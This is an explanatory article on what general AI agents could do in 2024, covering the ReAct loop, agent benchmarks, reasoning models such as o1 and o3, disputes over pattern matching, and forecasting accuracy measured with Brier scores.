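# General AI agents in 2024: what they could do and how far each capability had progressed

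## What was a general AI agent in 2024?

A general AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary software runs the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output and feeds back the results. This lets the model search the web, query a database, edit a file or buy something, instead of only describing how to do so. "General" means that the same system can attempt to resolve a bug report, search the literature or plan a trip, whereas earlier software agents mostly handled one narrow job.

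A chatbot, by contrast, only answers. Someone who asks it for the cheapest train to London gets advice and then has to book the ticket themselves. An agent with access to the booking site can find the ticket and buy it, so it could spend the money on the wrong one before anyone notices. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

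The boundary between chatbots and agents was blurry in 2024, and there was no agreed definition of an agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines an agent as a general-purpose AI that can make plans, adapt as it carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. Casper and colleagues, who catalogued the agents available at the end of 2024, looked for some significant combination of four properties rather than choosing a definition: the system works out how to reach a goal without exact instructions, affects the world with little human mediation, behaves as if it is pursuing an objective, and makes plans and executes them step by step. They also left out anything not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT running GPT-4o. That product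 could already search the web and summarise what it found, so a chatbot with a search function did not qualify.

The loose vocabulary irritated people who built these systems. In a blog note on *Building effective agents*, an article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Willison (2024) complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. The article distinguishes workflows, in which a developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in each one, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Some of Anthropic's customers used "agent" for both, so 2024 claims about how many companies had deployed agents may include workflows.

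### One turn of the loop

Agents in 2024 typically ran on a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out, named for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and starts again.

Suppose a user types "Book me the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Friday that arrives before noon." The software around the model, which developers call the scaffold or harness, puts this request into a text with a description of the available tools, such as tools for searching trains, booking a ticket and ending the task. The model reads the text and writes a thought, for example that it needs Friday's timetable first. Then it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and fills in the two stations and the date. The model has no connection to the railway, so the scaffold reads the tool call, runs the search and completes the turn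 by pasting the reply into the text as an observation: £48 for the 07:15, £52 for the 08:15, £39 for the 09:45.

On the next turn, the model receives the observation. The £39 train arrives at 12:02, so it fails the condition, and the model requests a booking on the 07:15. The booking fails because the £48 fare has just sold out. A fixed script might break here, but the model can write a new thought and book the 08:15. After the confirmation number arrives, the model decides to stop and calls the tool that ends the task. The scaffold can also stop the run. Anthropic describes a maximum number of turns as a common safeguard, along with pauses in which the agent asks a person for judgement. A payment would be a sensible point for such a pause.

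In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the agent at step t has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which is every observation and action so far, and it chooses the next action according to a policy π(a_t | c_t). They enlarged the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so that a thought also counts as an action. A thought is added to the context, where it can influence the next step, but it changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation. Every turn lengthens the context, which must fit within the model's context window. This is the number of tokens, units of text often shorter than a word, that the model can take into account at once.

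The loop made a modest difference to accuracy when Yao and colleagues tested it on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with no further training and only a few worked examples in the prompt. The model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, more than acting without thoughts (25.7%) but less than reasoning without any lookup (29.4%). On the fact-checking test Fever, ReAct got 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone.

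The two methods differed more in their errors than in their scores. The researchers read a sample of wrong HotpotQA answers and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone, but none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and in one frequent pattern the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The best results came from combining the methods so that one took over when the other ran out of steps or showed little confidence (35.1% on HotpotQA, 64.6% on Fever).

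On two tests closer to real agent work, a household text game called ALFWorld and a simulated web shop, ReAct beat systems trained specifically for the task by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the gains in tasks such as ALFWorld came from worked examples that closely resembled the test problem and owed little to the interleaving of thought and action. It also reports that changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to treating the 2022 scores as evidence of planning ability. It is a weaker objection to the loop as engineering, since an agent still needs a way to tell the model that, for example, a fare has sold out.

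The scaffold deserves as much attention as the model. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with file locations after it had moved to a different folder. The engineers fixed this without changing the model, by making the tool accept only full file paths. They report spending more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

### Generality, intelligence and agency

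A loop of this kind can fail for different reasons. *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI*, by Shashwat Goel, writing as shash42 (2025), helps tell them apart by dividing the goal of a "generally-intelligent agent" into three qualities. Generality is usefulness across as many tasks and fields as possible. Intelligence, in Goel's particular sense, is the ability to learn new skills from as few experiences as possible. Agency is planning and performing a long chain of actions.

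Goel separates capabilities because they do not develop together. Machines may struggle with things people find easy, such as controlling a body, and easily do things people find hard, such as knowing about many subjects. So Goel treats progress as a set of capabilities to measure one at a time, each of which may jump when researchers work out how to train it. For agents, these are reasoning, information seeking, tool use and acting over many steps, the last of which also involves memory and teams of agents. A failure in any one of them can ruin the train booking, and a single score for "agent ability" would not show which one failed. The model might misjudge which fare meets the condition, never check whether the fare is still on sale, or put the date into the tool call in the wrong format. It might also get all of this right but lose track of the noon deadline forty steps into planning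 a longer trip.

Goel leaves intelligence, in the sense of fast learning, for the future and excludes vision entirely. Excluding vision matters for 2024 because by October one commercial model could operate a computer from screenshots.

Broad knowledge was the part of generality already largely in place in 2024, and an agent got it from the model at its core. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a late-2022 version of GPT-3 scored around 44% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored around 86%. At the end of 2024, the best systems averaged above 92% on undergraduate-level tests in subjects such as chemistry and law. The models' knowledge was this broad because developers trained them on a large part of the internet, which covers nearly every field that people write about. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which assesses somewhat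 later models, credits that training with giving them far more knowledge than any human has.

Models' knowledge had odd gaps, and they commonly made up citations and biographies. The same *International AI Safety Report* describes a model that had learned from the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" but still could not reliably say who the ninth Chancellor was. But a lack of general knowledge was seldom the obvious obstacle for agents. They had more trouble using what they knew over a long series of steps.

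### From AutoGPT to the agents of 2024

AutoGPT was the first agent to reach a wide public. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video game company, released it on 30 March 2023, weeks after GPT-4 came out. A user gave it a role and a goal, and it broke the goal into sub-tasks and worked through them with web browsing and file storage. It became hugely popular but did not work very well. It invented facts, repeated completed sub-tasks, and ran up costs because every step required another paid call to GPT-4. Over the next year and a half, models improved and their connections to tools became more standardised. OpenAI introduced function calling, which gave tool calls a regular format, and in late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Anthropic attributed the arrival of working agents to models getting better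 at planning, using tools and recovering from errors. Of the 67 systems that Casper and colleagues indexed, developers deployed about half in the second half of 2024, and 50 specialised in software engineering or computer use. The compilers left out AutoGPT because they counted it as a development framework rather than an agent, and ReAct because they excluded open-source systems that could no longer compete off the shelf.

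These are the releases and announcements of 2024 that matter most for agents:

- 15 February: Google DeepMind introduced Gemini 1.5, with a context window of up to one million tokens.
- 4 March: Anthropic introduced the Claude 3 models, of which Opus was the largest.
- 13 May: OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech.
- June: Anthropic launched the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- September: OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before it answers. The full o1 followed in December.
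- 22 October: Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a public test version of computer use, in which the model works a screen, cursor and keyboard.
- December: Google announced Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser, but did not yet release it widely.
- 20 December: OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1.

Two different models share the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a score under that name means little without the model's release month. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases improved Claude models that can control your computer* (2024) noted that the second came within four months of the first. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports clear gains for the second model in coding and tool use.

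o3 needs a firmer rule. The state of 2024 means what people could use by 31 December 2024, and o3 was not among those things. OpenAI (2025) released it on 16 April 2025, after training it to work out when and how to use tools. Its December scores therefore count as announced only. The distinction is not pedantic. On a test built from real software engineering tasks, 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* gives 71.7% for o3 against 48.9% for o1, so counting o3 would make the year look a good deal stronger than it was for anyone building an agent at the time. Bengio's note in the *International AI Safety Report* adds that there was no public information yet about how o3 did on open-ended, real-world work. Operator, OpenAI's own computer-using agent, also falls outside, since it appeared only in January 2025.

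All of these systems are old by late 2026. The successor catalogue, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers only 30 highly agentic and widely used products. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the literature up to August 2026, still find that the field is based on the loop of action and observation, but the agents they survey also work with robots and laboratory instruments. They judge that the range of things agents can act on has grown more convincingly than the evidence that agents finish the job, recover from errors and stay within their authority.

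### How a benchmark scores an agent

Most of what we know about the agents of 2024 comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A chatbot can be tested with a list of questions and an answer key, but an agent also needs an environment to act in, such as a working copy of a booking site with a frozen timetable, which the designers can reset before each attempt. The agent gets the task in words and runs until it stops or reaches a limit. A checker, often a short program, then inspects the result and ignores any claim by the agent that it succeeded. For the Leeds train, the checker would look in the site's database for one ticket, on the right Friday, at the lowest fare among trains arriving before noon.

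The success rate over N tasks is (s_1 + … + s_N) / N, where s_i is 1 if the agent passes task i and 0 if it does not. It gives no partial credit, so an agent that finds the right train but books it for the wrong day scores zero, the same as one that crashes on opening the site. Checkers also make mistakes. In a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues found that 29% were correct answers worded differently from the key.

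An agent's success rate is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same tasks. Zhu and Cai quote the original results of two benchmarks widely used in 2024. On WebArena, which uses replica websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks and people completed 78.24%. On OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop software, the best system scored below 12.2% and people scored 72.4%. People failed more than a fifth of the tasks on both benchmarks, so an agent could match them while scoring well below 100%.

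Strictly speaking, each of these figures measures a whole system rather than a model alone. Zhu and Cai define the system under test as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates the task. A change to any of them can change the score. Two teams that test the same model with different tools, step limits or retry rules can therefore publish different numbers without either having made a mistake.

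## How well could the models reason step by step?

Reasoning tests come closest to measuring the model alone, because a mathematics question or logic puzzle needs no website and usually no tools. On a hard mathematics exam for American school students, GPT-4o got about 9% of the questions right at the first attempt and o1 got 74%. People have since argued about whether the models had learned to reason or had become better at matching new questions to solutions in their training data. The answer matters for agents because they often face situations that nobody has written a solution for.

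### Chain of thought and the training of o1

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so if it has to answer at once, it does no more work on a hard sum than on an easy one. A chain of thought lets it do more by writing out intermediate steps, each of which joins the context and can be used in the next. For example, a model might be asked the cost of three £48 tickets and two £39 tickets with a 10% group discount. If it answers immediately, it must produce the total in one go. With a chain of thought, it can split the problem into easier steps: 3 × 48 = 144, 2 × 39 = 78, 144 + 78 = 222, and 222 × 0.9 = 199.80.

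Before o1, people mostly got chains of thought by prompting a model with a few worked examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step". The model could write plausible steps because it had seen many worked solutions, but its training did little to make those steps lead to the right answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning to train o1's chain of thought. Usually in this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. This works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to spot and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed.

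OpenAI did not publish how o3 worked, so outsiders had to guess. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) speculates that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought and used a second model to evaluate them. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that one model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning was enough to explain the results, and notes that OpenAI employees had described o3 that way. The simpler, single-model explanation looks better in hindsight. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the openly released DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

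The benefits varied by subject and task. On single attempts at GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. This is roughly what one would expect if the training mainly helped with long derivations and calculations. OpenAI's human raters also preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some ordinary language tasks.

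### Why more computation helped, and how slowly

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the school mathematics exam, one against the computation used in training and the other against the computation used in answering (inference-time compute). Both used a logarithmic scale for compute, and accuracy rose in roughly a straight line on each, so accuracy ≈ a + b log C, where C is the compute and a and b are constants. Multiplying the compute by a given factor therefore adds roughly the same number of points each time. If ten times the compute adds ten points, adding another ten takes a hundred times the original compute.

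OpenAI did not explain this shape, but a plausible reason is that problems differ enormously in how much compute they need. Suppose the easiest problem on a test needs compute c_min, the hardest needs c_max, and the others are spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. A model with compute budget C then solves a share log(C/c_min) / log(c_max/c_min) of the test, which is a straight line on a chart like OpenAI's. The line has to flatten by the time it reaches 100%, and it gives no information about problems that the model could not solve with any budget.

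A model can use the extra compute in two main ways. It can write a longer chain of thought, in which it can detect an error and build on partial results. Or it can attempt the question many times from scratch and then use a rule, most simply a majority vote, to pick one answer.

Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of three attempts is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and the majority of five is right about 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 35% with three attempts and 32% with five. But wrong answers often differ. If the model is right 40% of the time and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always be the most common among 64 attempts.

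The exam in OpenAI's charts, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers have room to scatter. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question. This may be why voting helped the o1 models more on AIME:

| Model | AIME 2024, single attempt | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond, single attempt | GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 |
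|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

These are OpenAI's own figures. GPT-4o breaks the pattern, probably because it so rarely got an AIME question right that a vote had little to find. (OpenAI's text gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME, while its table gives 9.3%.)

Using a trained scoring model to choose among the same attempts can work better than voting. When OpenAI ranked 1,000 attempts at each AIME question this way, o1 scored 93%, or 13.9 questions out of 15, compared with 11.1 for a single attempt. OpenAI based its claim that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States on the 13.9 score.

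An agent can't always use these methods. It can generate several answers about which train to book and pick the most common one, but it can't make the booking itself several times, because each attempt would reserve a real ticket.

### From GPT-4o to o3

o1's single-attempt scores are impressive enough without the voting. On GPQA Diamond, o1 did better than the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to answer the same questions. OpenAI was careful to add that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. It also ran o1 at its highest compute setting, so someone using the model in an ordinary way might have seen lower scores.

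AIME scores may also reflect contamination, meaning that the questions or their answers were in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues note that the reasoning models of early 2025 did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although students found the 2025 exam easier. They did not test o1 for this, and a leak of a few questions would hardly explain a 65-point rise.

OpenAI announced still higher scores for o3, 96.7% on AIME and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, according to charts that Willison (2024) copied down in *Live blog* during the company's broadcast of 20 December. The charts put o1 at 83.3% and 78.0%, which are its scores from a vote among 64 attempts. The o3 scores may well come from votes too, but the charts did not show the method. The difference between o3's 96.7% and o1's single-attempt 74.4% should therefore not be taken as a measure of progress.

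#### ARC-AGI and its price

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test how well a system adapts to something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Models trained on most of the internet scored very poorly. Interconnects lists GPT-4 at 2% and GPT-4o at 5%. OpenAI's chart puts o1-preview at 13% (Interconnects gives 21%) and o1 at 25% to 32%, depending on how much reasoning effort it used. Neither source gives the number of attempts behind these scores.

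ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 on 100 of its unpublished puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize did not describe how the final answer was chosen, but Interconnects infers a majority vote. The extra points came from more attempts rather than longer chains of thought, since both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt (33.5 million tokens in total for the first run and 5.7 billion for the second). The second run used about 172 times as much compute and scored 12 points higher, a gain of roughly five points for each tenfold increase in compute.

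The cost of these runs depends on when one asks, because every figure is an estimate at retail prices:

- In December 2024, Willison noted a published cost of $6,677 for six attempts at each of 400 public puzzles, about $17 a puzzle. ARC Prize did not publish a cost for the larger runs.
- In 2025, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported a far higher estimate for the larger runs. It also quoted the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle.
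- ARC Prize's latest figures, from December 2025, use the price of OpenAI's o3-pro model. They come to $26 a puzzle for six attempts and $4,560 for 1,024, or $456,000 for all 100 puzzles.

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

ARC Prize called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, and it was far beyond what GPT-4o could do. But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. o3 also failed some puzzles that people find very easy. A large combination of programs from a public competition, each using little computing power, had reached 81% on another hidden set of puzzles, so a high score did not require general reasoning. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize tested.

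#### FrontierMath

o3's least secure score is the one on FrontierMath. The research institute Epoch AI introduced this benchmark in November 2024, with hundreds of original problems by more than 70 mathematicians. About a quarter of them were closer to olympiad or undergraduate problems than to research. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* gives o3 25.2%, against 2% for existing models. OpenAI did not make clear whether this was a single attempt or a vote, and its announcement also included a second o3 score of 10% or less.

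It later emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that OpenAI had access to nearly all of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI kept back 50 problems for independent testing. The two organisations said that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to that agreement, the 25.2% score was hard to reproduce. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25% in Epoch AI's results by September 2025. GPT-5 came closest with 24.83%, and the released o3 was in fifth place. The December score was evidence of what OpenAI could achieve with a great deal of effort, but a poor guide to the performance customers would see.

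### The case that it was pattern matching

A high score on a fixed test could come from reasoning or recall. One way to try to tell which is to change a question in a way that shouldn't matter to someone who understands it.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Apple researchers, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. It turned them into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Some small models scored very differently from one set of variants to another. The best and worst of Gemma2-9B's 50 scores were more than 12 points apart. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the scores on the variants, which may mean that the originals had leaked into training data.

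Changing the numbers in the questions produced very little evidence against the leading models of 2024, though, because their scores hardly changed. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the 100 original questions and 94.9% on the variants. o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 series, rose from 93.0% to 94.5%, and o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also concede that their results would lose statistical significance under a test that their critics prefer.

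Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. o1-mini subtracted the five and got 185. In another question, o1-preview was given the current prices of some school supplies and told that prices had been 10% lower last year. It took 10% off and answered $261.90, when the right answer was $291. Across the test, accuracy fell to 63.1% for GPT-4o, 66.0% for o1-mini and 77.4% for o1-preview.

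Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. A less damning explanation is that the models may have assumed every number in a question mattered. That assumption is usually right for school problems, which rarely include irrelevant facts, and a pupil who made it might subtract the small kiwis too. The study did not test people on the altered questions, so we can't tell how many would have made the same mistake. Either way, the failure is serious for agents, because web pages and emails are full of irrelevant numbers.

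#### Disguised puzzles

PlanBench provides stronger evidence because it tests planning directly and can disguise a familiar problem. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 puzzles that involve rearranging three to five blocks by moving one at a time, with solutions of 2 to 16 steps. It then tested them on the same puzzles with the usual words replaced by unrelated ones. The logic stays the same, so a model that solves a puzzle by working through the rules should still be able to solve the disguised version.

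The models without o1's training did far worse on the disguised puzzles than on the plain ones, which makes their performance hard to describe as planning in any general sense. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain puzzles but only one of the 600 disguised ones. GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the plain puzzles and none of the disguised ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best of these models on the plain puzzles, solved 62.6% of them but only five of the disguised ones. Explaining the disguise in the prompt helped only slightly, raising GPT-4's score to 10%.

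o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The disguise had been public since 2022, so the researchers also made a new one out of random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%. Recall of familiar block puzzles can't explain more than a third of the answers being right when every word is new. But a reliable planner would not have lost 60 points to a change of vocabulary either. In a follow-up, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, found a similar drop on puzzles about delivering packages, from 94% to 52%. o1-mini managed only 3.5% on the block puzzles with random strings.

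The researchers had long argued that language models only retrieve approximate answers. They now described o1 as an approximate reasoner, which is a considerable concession and seems about right. They also found three weaknesses that matter for agents:

- **Length.** On 110 plain puzzles that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. A limit on its reasoning tokens may have held it back.
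- **Impossible goals.** When the researchers made 100 plain puzzles unsolvable, o1-preview recognised this in 27 cases. In 54 it produced a full plan that could not work, and in the other 19 it returned an empty plan without saying why.
- **Cost.** A hundred puzzles cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

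The last comparison is a little unfair because Fast Downward needs someone to write out the problem in a formal language first. Language models are good at that kind of translation, so the researchers suggest having the model translate the problem and the planner solve it.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reopened the argument by testing newer reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of N disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

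On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, their accuracy still collapsed at about the same difficulty.

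Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, found that the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. These puzzles involve ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi results measured the ability to write out a long answer without error more than the ability to reason. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens of an answer right with probability p^T, which is only about 37% for p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though there were too few trials to give a precise figure.

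The Apple team then revised its paper, removing the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. It kept its conclusion and had a good reply to the objection about Hanoi. With 8 disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of room for their answer. On the river puzzle, models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

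*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results partly supported each side. The model still struggled with Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time so that the length of the answer could not be the problem. On solvable river puzzles, it handled as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

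The word "illusion" is too strong. A model that can write a correct program for 15 disks has some grasp of the method, and an agent that can run programs would solve the puzzle that way. The results support the narrower finding that these models could know a procedure and still make a mistake when carrying it out step by step without running code. That is a problem for an agent when some of its steps can't be handed to a program.

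### Mathematical reasoning in late 2026

AI systems now score far higher than they did in 2024. When FrontierMath appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao said its hardest problems would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch AI has since added an even harder tier of 50 problems, written as short research projects. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that an AI system had solved 23 of the 48 non-public problems in this tier (48%). Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers did not see them. The system could call its models an unlimited number of times, so the score is for a whole agent system with a very large budget.

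FrontierMath checks only the final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that a model can reach a right answer by a shortcut or a lucky pattern, so even a very hard test of this kind leaves some doubt about the reasoning. Computer-checked proofs remove most of that doubt. In the proof assistant Lean, every definition and step is written as code. If the code states the problem faithfully and compiles, the proof is correct.

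He (2026), who has applied machine learning to mathematics since 2017, describes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* how quickly AI has taken over this work. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project of several years to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, assuming the mathematics known by about the 1980s. Claude completed the whole proof in September 2026. Automatic translation of mathematics into Lean only began to work well that year, and the paper gives it as one of the main reasons the field has moved so fast. The paper says 2026 may be the most significant year in mathematics since Euclid.

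## How well could they judge uncertain questions?

A proof assistant can check every step of a proof, but agents often have to act on questions that no program can settle in time. Suppose the user who wants the Leeds train also needs a hotel room in London, and rail workers are threatening to strike that Friday. A non-refundable room costs £100 and a refundable one £140. The better choice depends on how likely the strike is, and the agent can judge this only from news reports, past disputes and the model's general knowledge.

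In 2024 the best models judged uncertain questions about as well as the median answer in a survey of ordinary people, and clearly worse than the best human forecasters. By late 2026 the best models were almost as good as those forecasters.

### Bayes' rule, calibration and the Brier score

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

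P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

Suppose one threatened strike in five goes ahead, so P(H) = 0.2, and the agent finds a report that talks have collapsed. If such reports appear before 80% of the strikes that go ahead and 20% of those that unions call off, the probability of a strike rises to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. The user pays for the refundable room only if the trip happens, so its expected cost falls from £112 to £70, and the agent should now choose it over the £100 room.

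The arithmetic is easy, but the agent has to estimate how often such reports come before strikes, and whether a second article is new evidence or a rewrite of the first. If it counted a rewrite as independent evidence of the same strength, it would raise its forecast from 50% to 80% without any new information. Such mistakes are hard to detect from a single outcome, since an event with a true probability of 20% still happens one time in five. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together.

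A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. For one question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that each of ten threatened strikes will go ahead, and five do. Anna says 50% every time and scores 0.25. Ben says 80% for five of them, of which four go ahead, and 20% for the other five, of which one goes ahead. He scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben is better at telling the strikes that will happen from those that won't, a skill forecasters call discrimination. If he had overstated his confidence by saying 100% and 0%, his two misses would have raised his score to 0.20.

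If the true probability of an event is p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest when f = p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The second term depends only on how unpredictable the event is, so Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

### The forecasting tests of 2024

Each forecasting test had to keep the model from having already read about the outcome. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models on 914 yes-or-no questions about past events, taken from five forecasting sites. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended, and the news search returned only articles from before the simulated date of each forecast. The researchers chose those simulated dates using each question's scheduled closing date,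 not the date it resolved. A question such as "Will this happen by December?" resolves early only if the event happens, so counting back from the resolution date would have revealed the answer.

Their system split each question into sub-questions, searched for news, and gave GPT-4 summaries of the 15 most relevant articles. The team prompted the model to give arguments on both sides, make a first estimate, and then check it against how often similar things had happened before. The system averaged six forecasts after trimming the extremes. Three came from standard GPT-4 and three from a version trained on model-written forecasts that were more accurate than the crowd's.

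The system scored 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the crowd forecasts on the same sites. GPT-4 scored 0.206 without news or extra training and 0.186 with news alone, so access to news accounted for most of the system's improvement.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) prevented leakage more securely by asking only about events that had not happened yet. Its 1,000 questions came from prediction markets, forecasting sites and regularly updated datasets, such as counts of protests in Niger. It put 200 of these to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Each superforecaster answered at least 20. The median superforecaster forecast scored 0.096 and the median public forecast 0.121. The best model, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when given the crowd's current forecast on market questions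 and 0.136 without it.

Half of the questions in the full set asked about pairs of events, such as whether the stock market would reach a record high and the economy would also enter a recession. Models did particularly badly on these. With them included, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130, well behind the superforecasters' 0.076. The superforecasters never saw the pairs, so the researchers estimated their answers crudely, by multiplying their forecasts for the individual events as if the events were independent.

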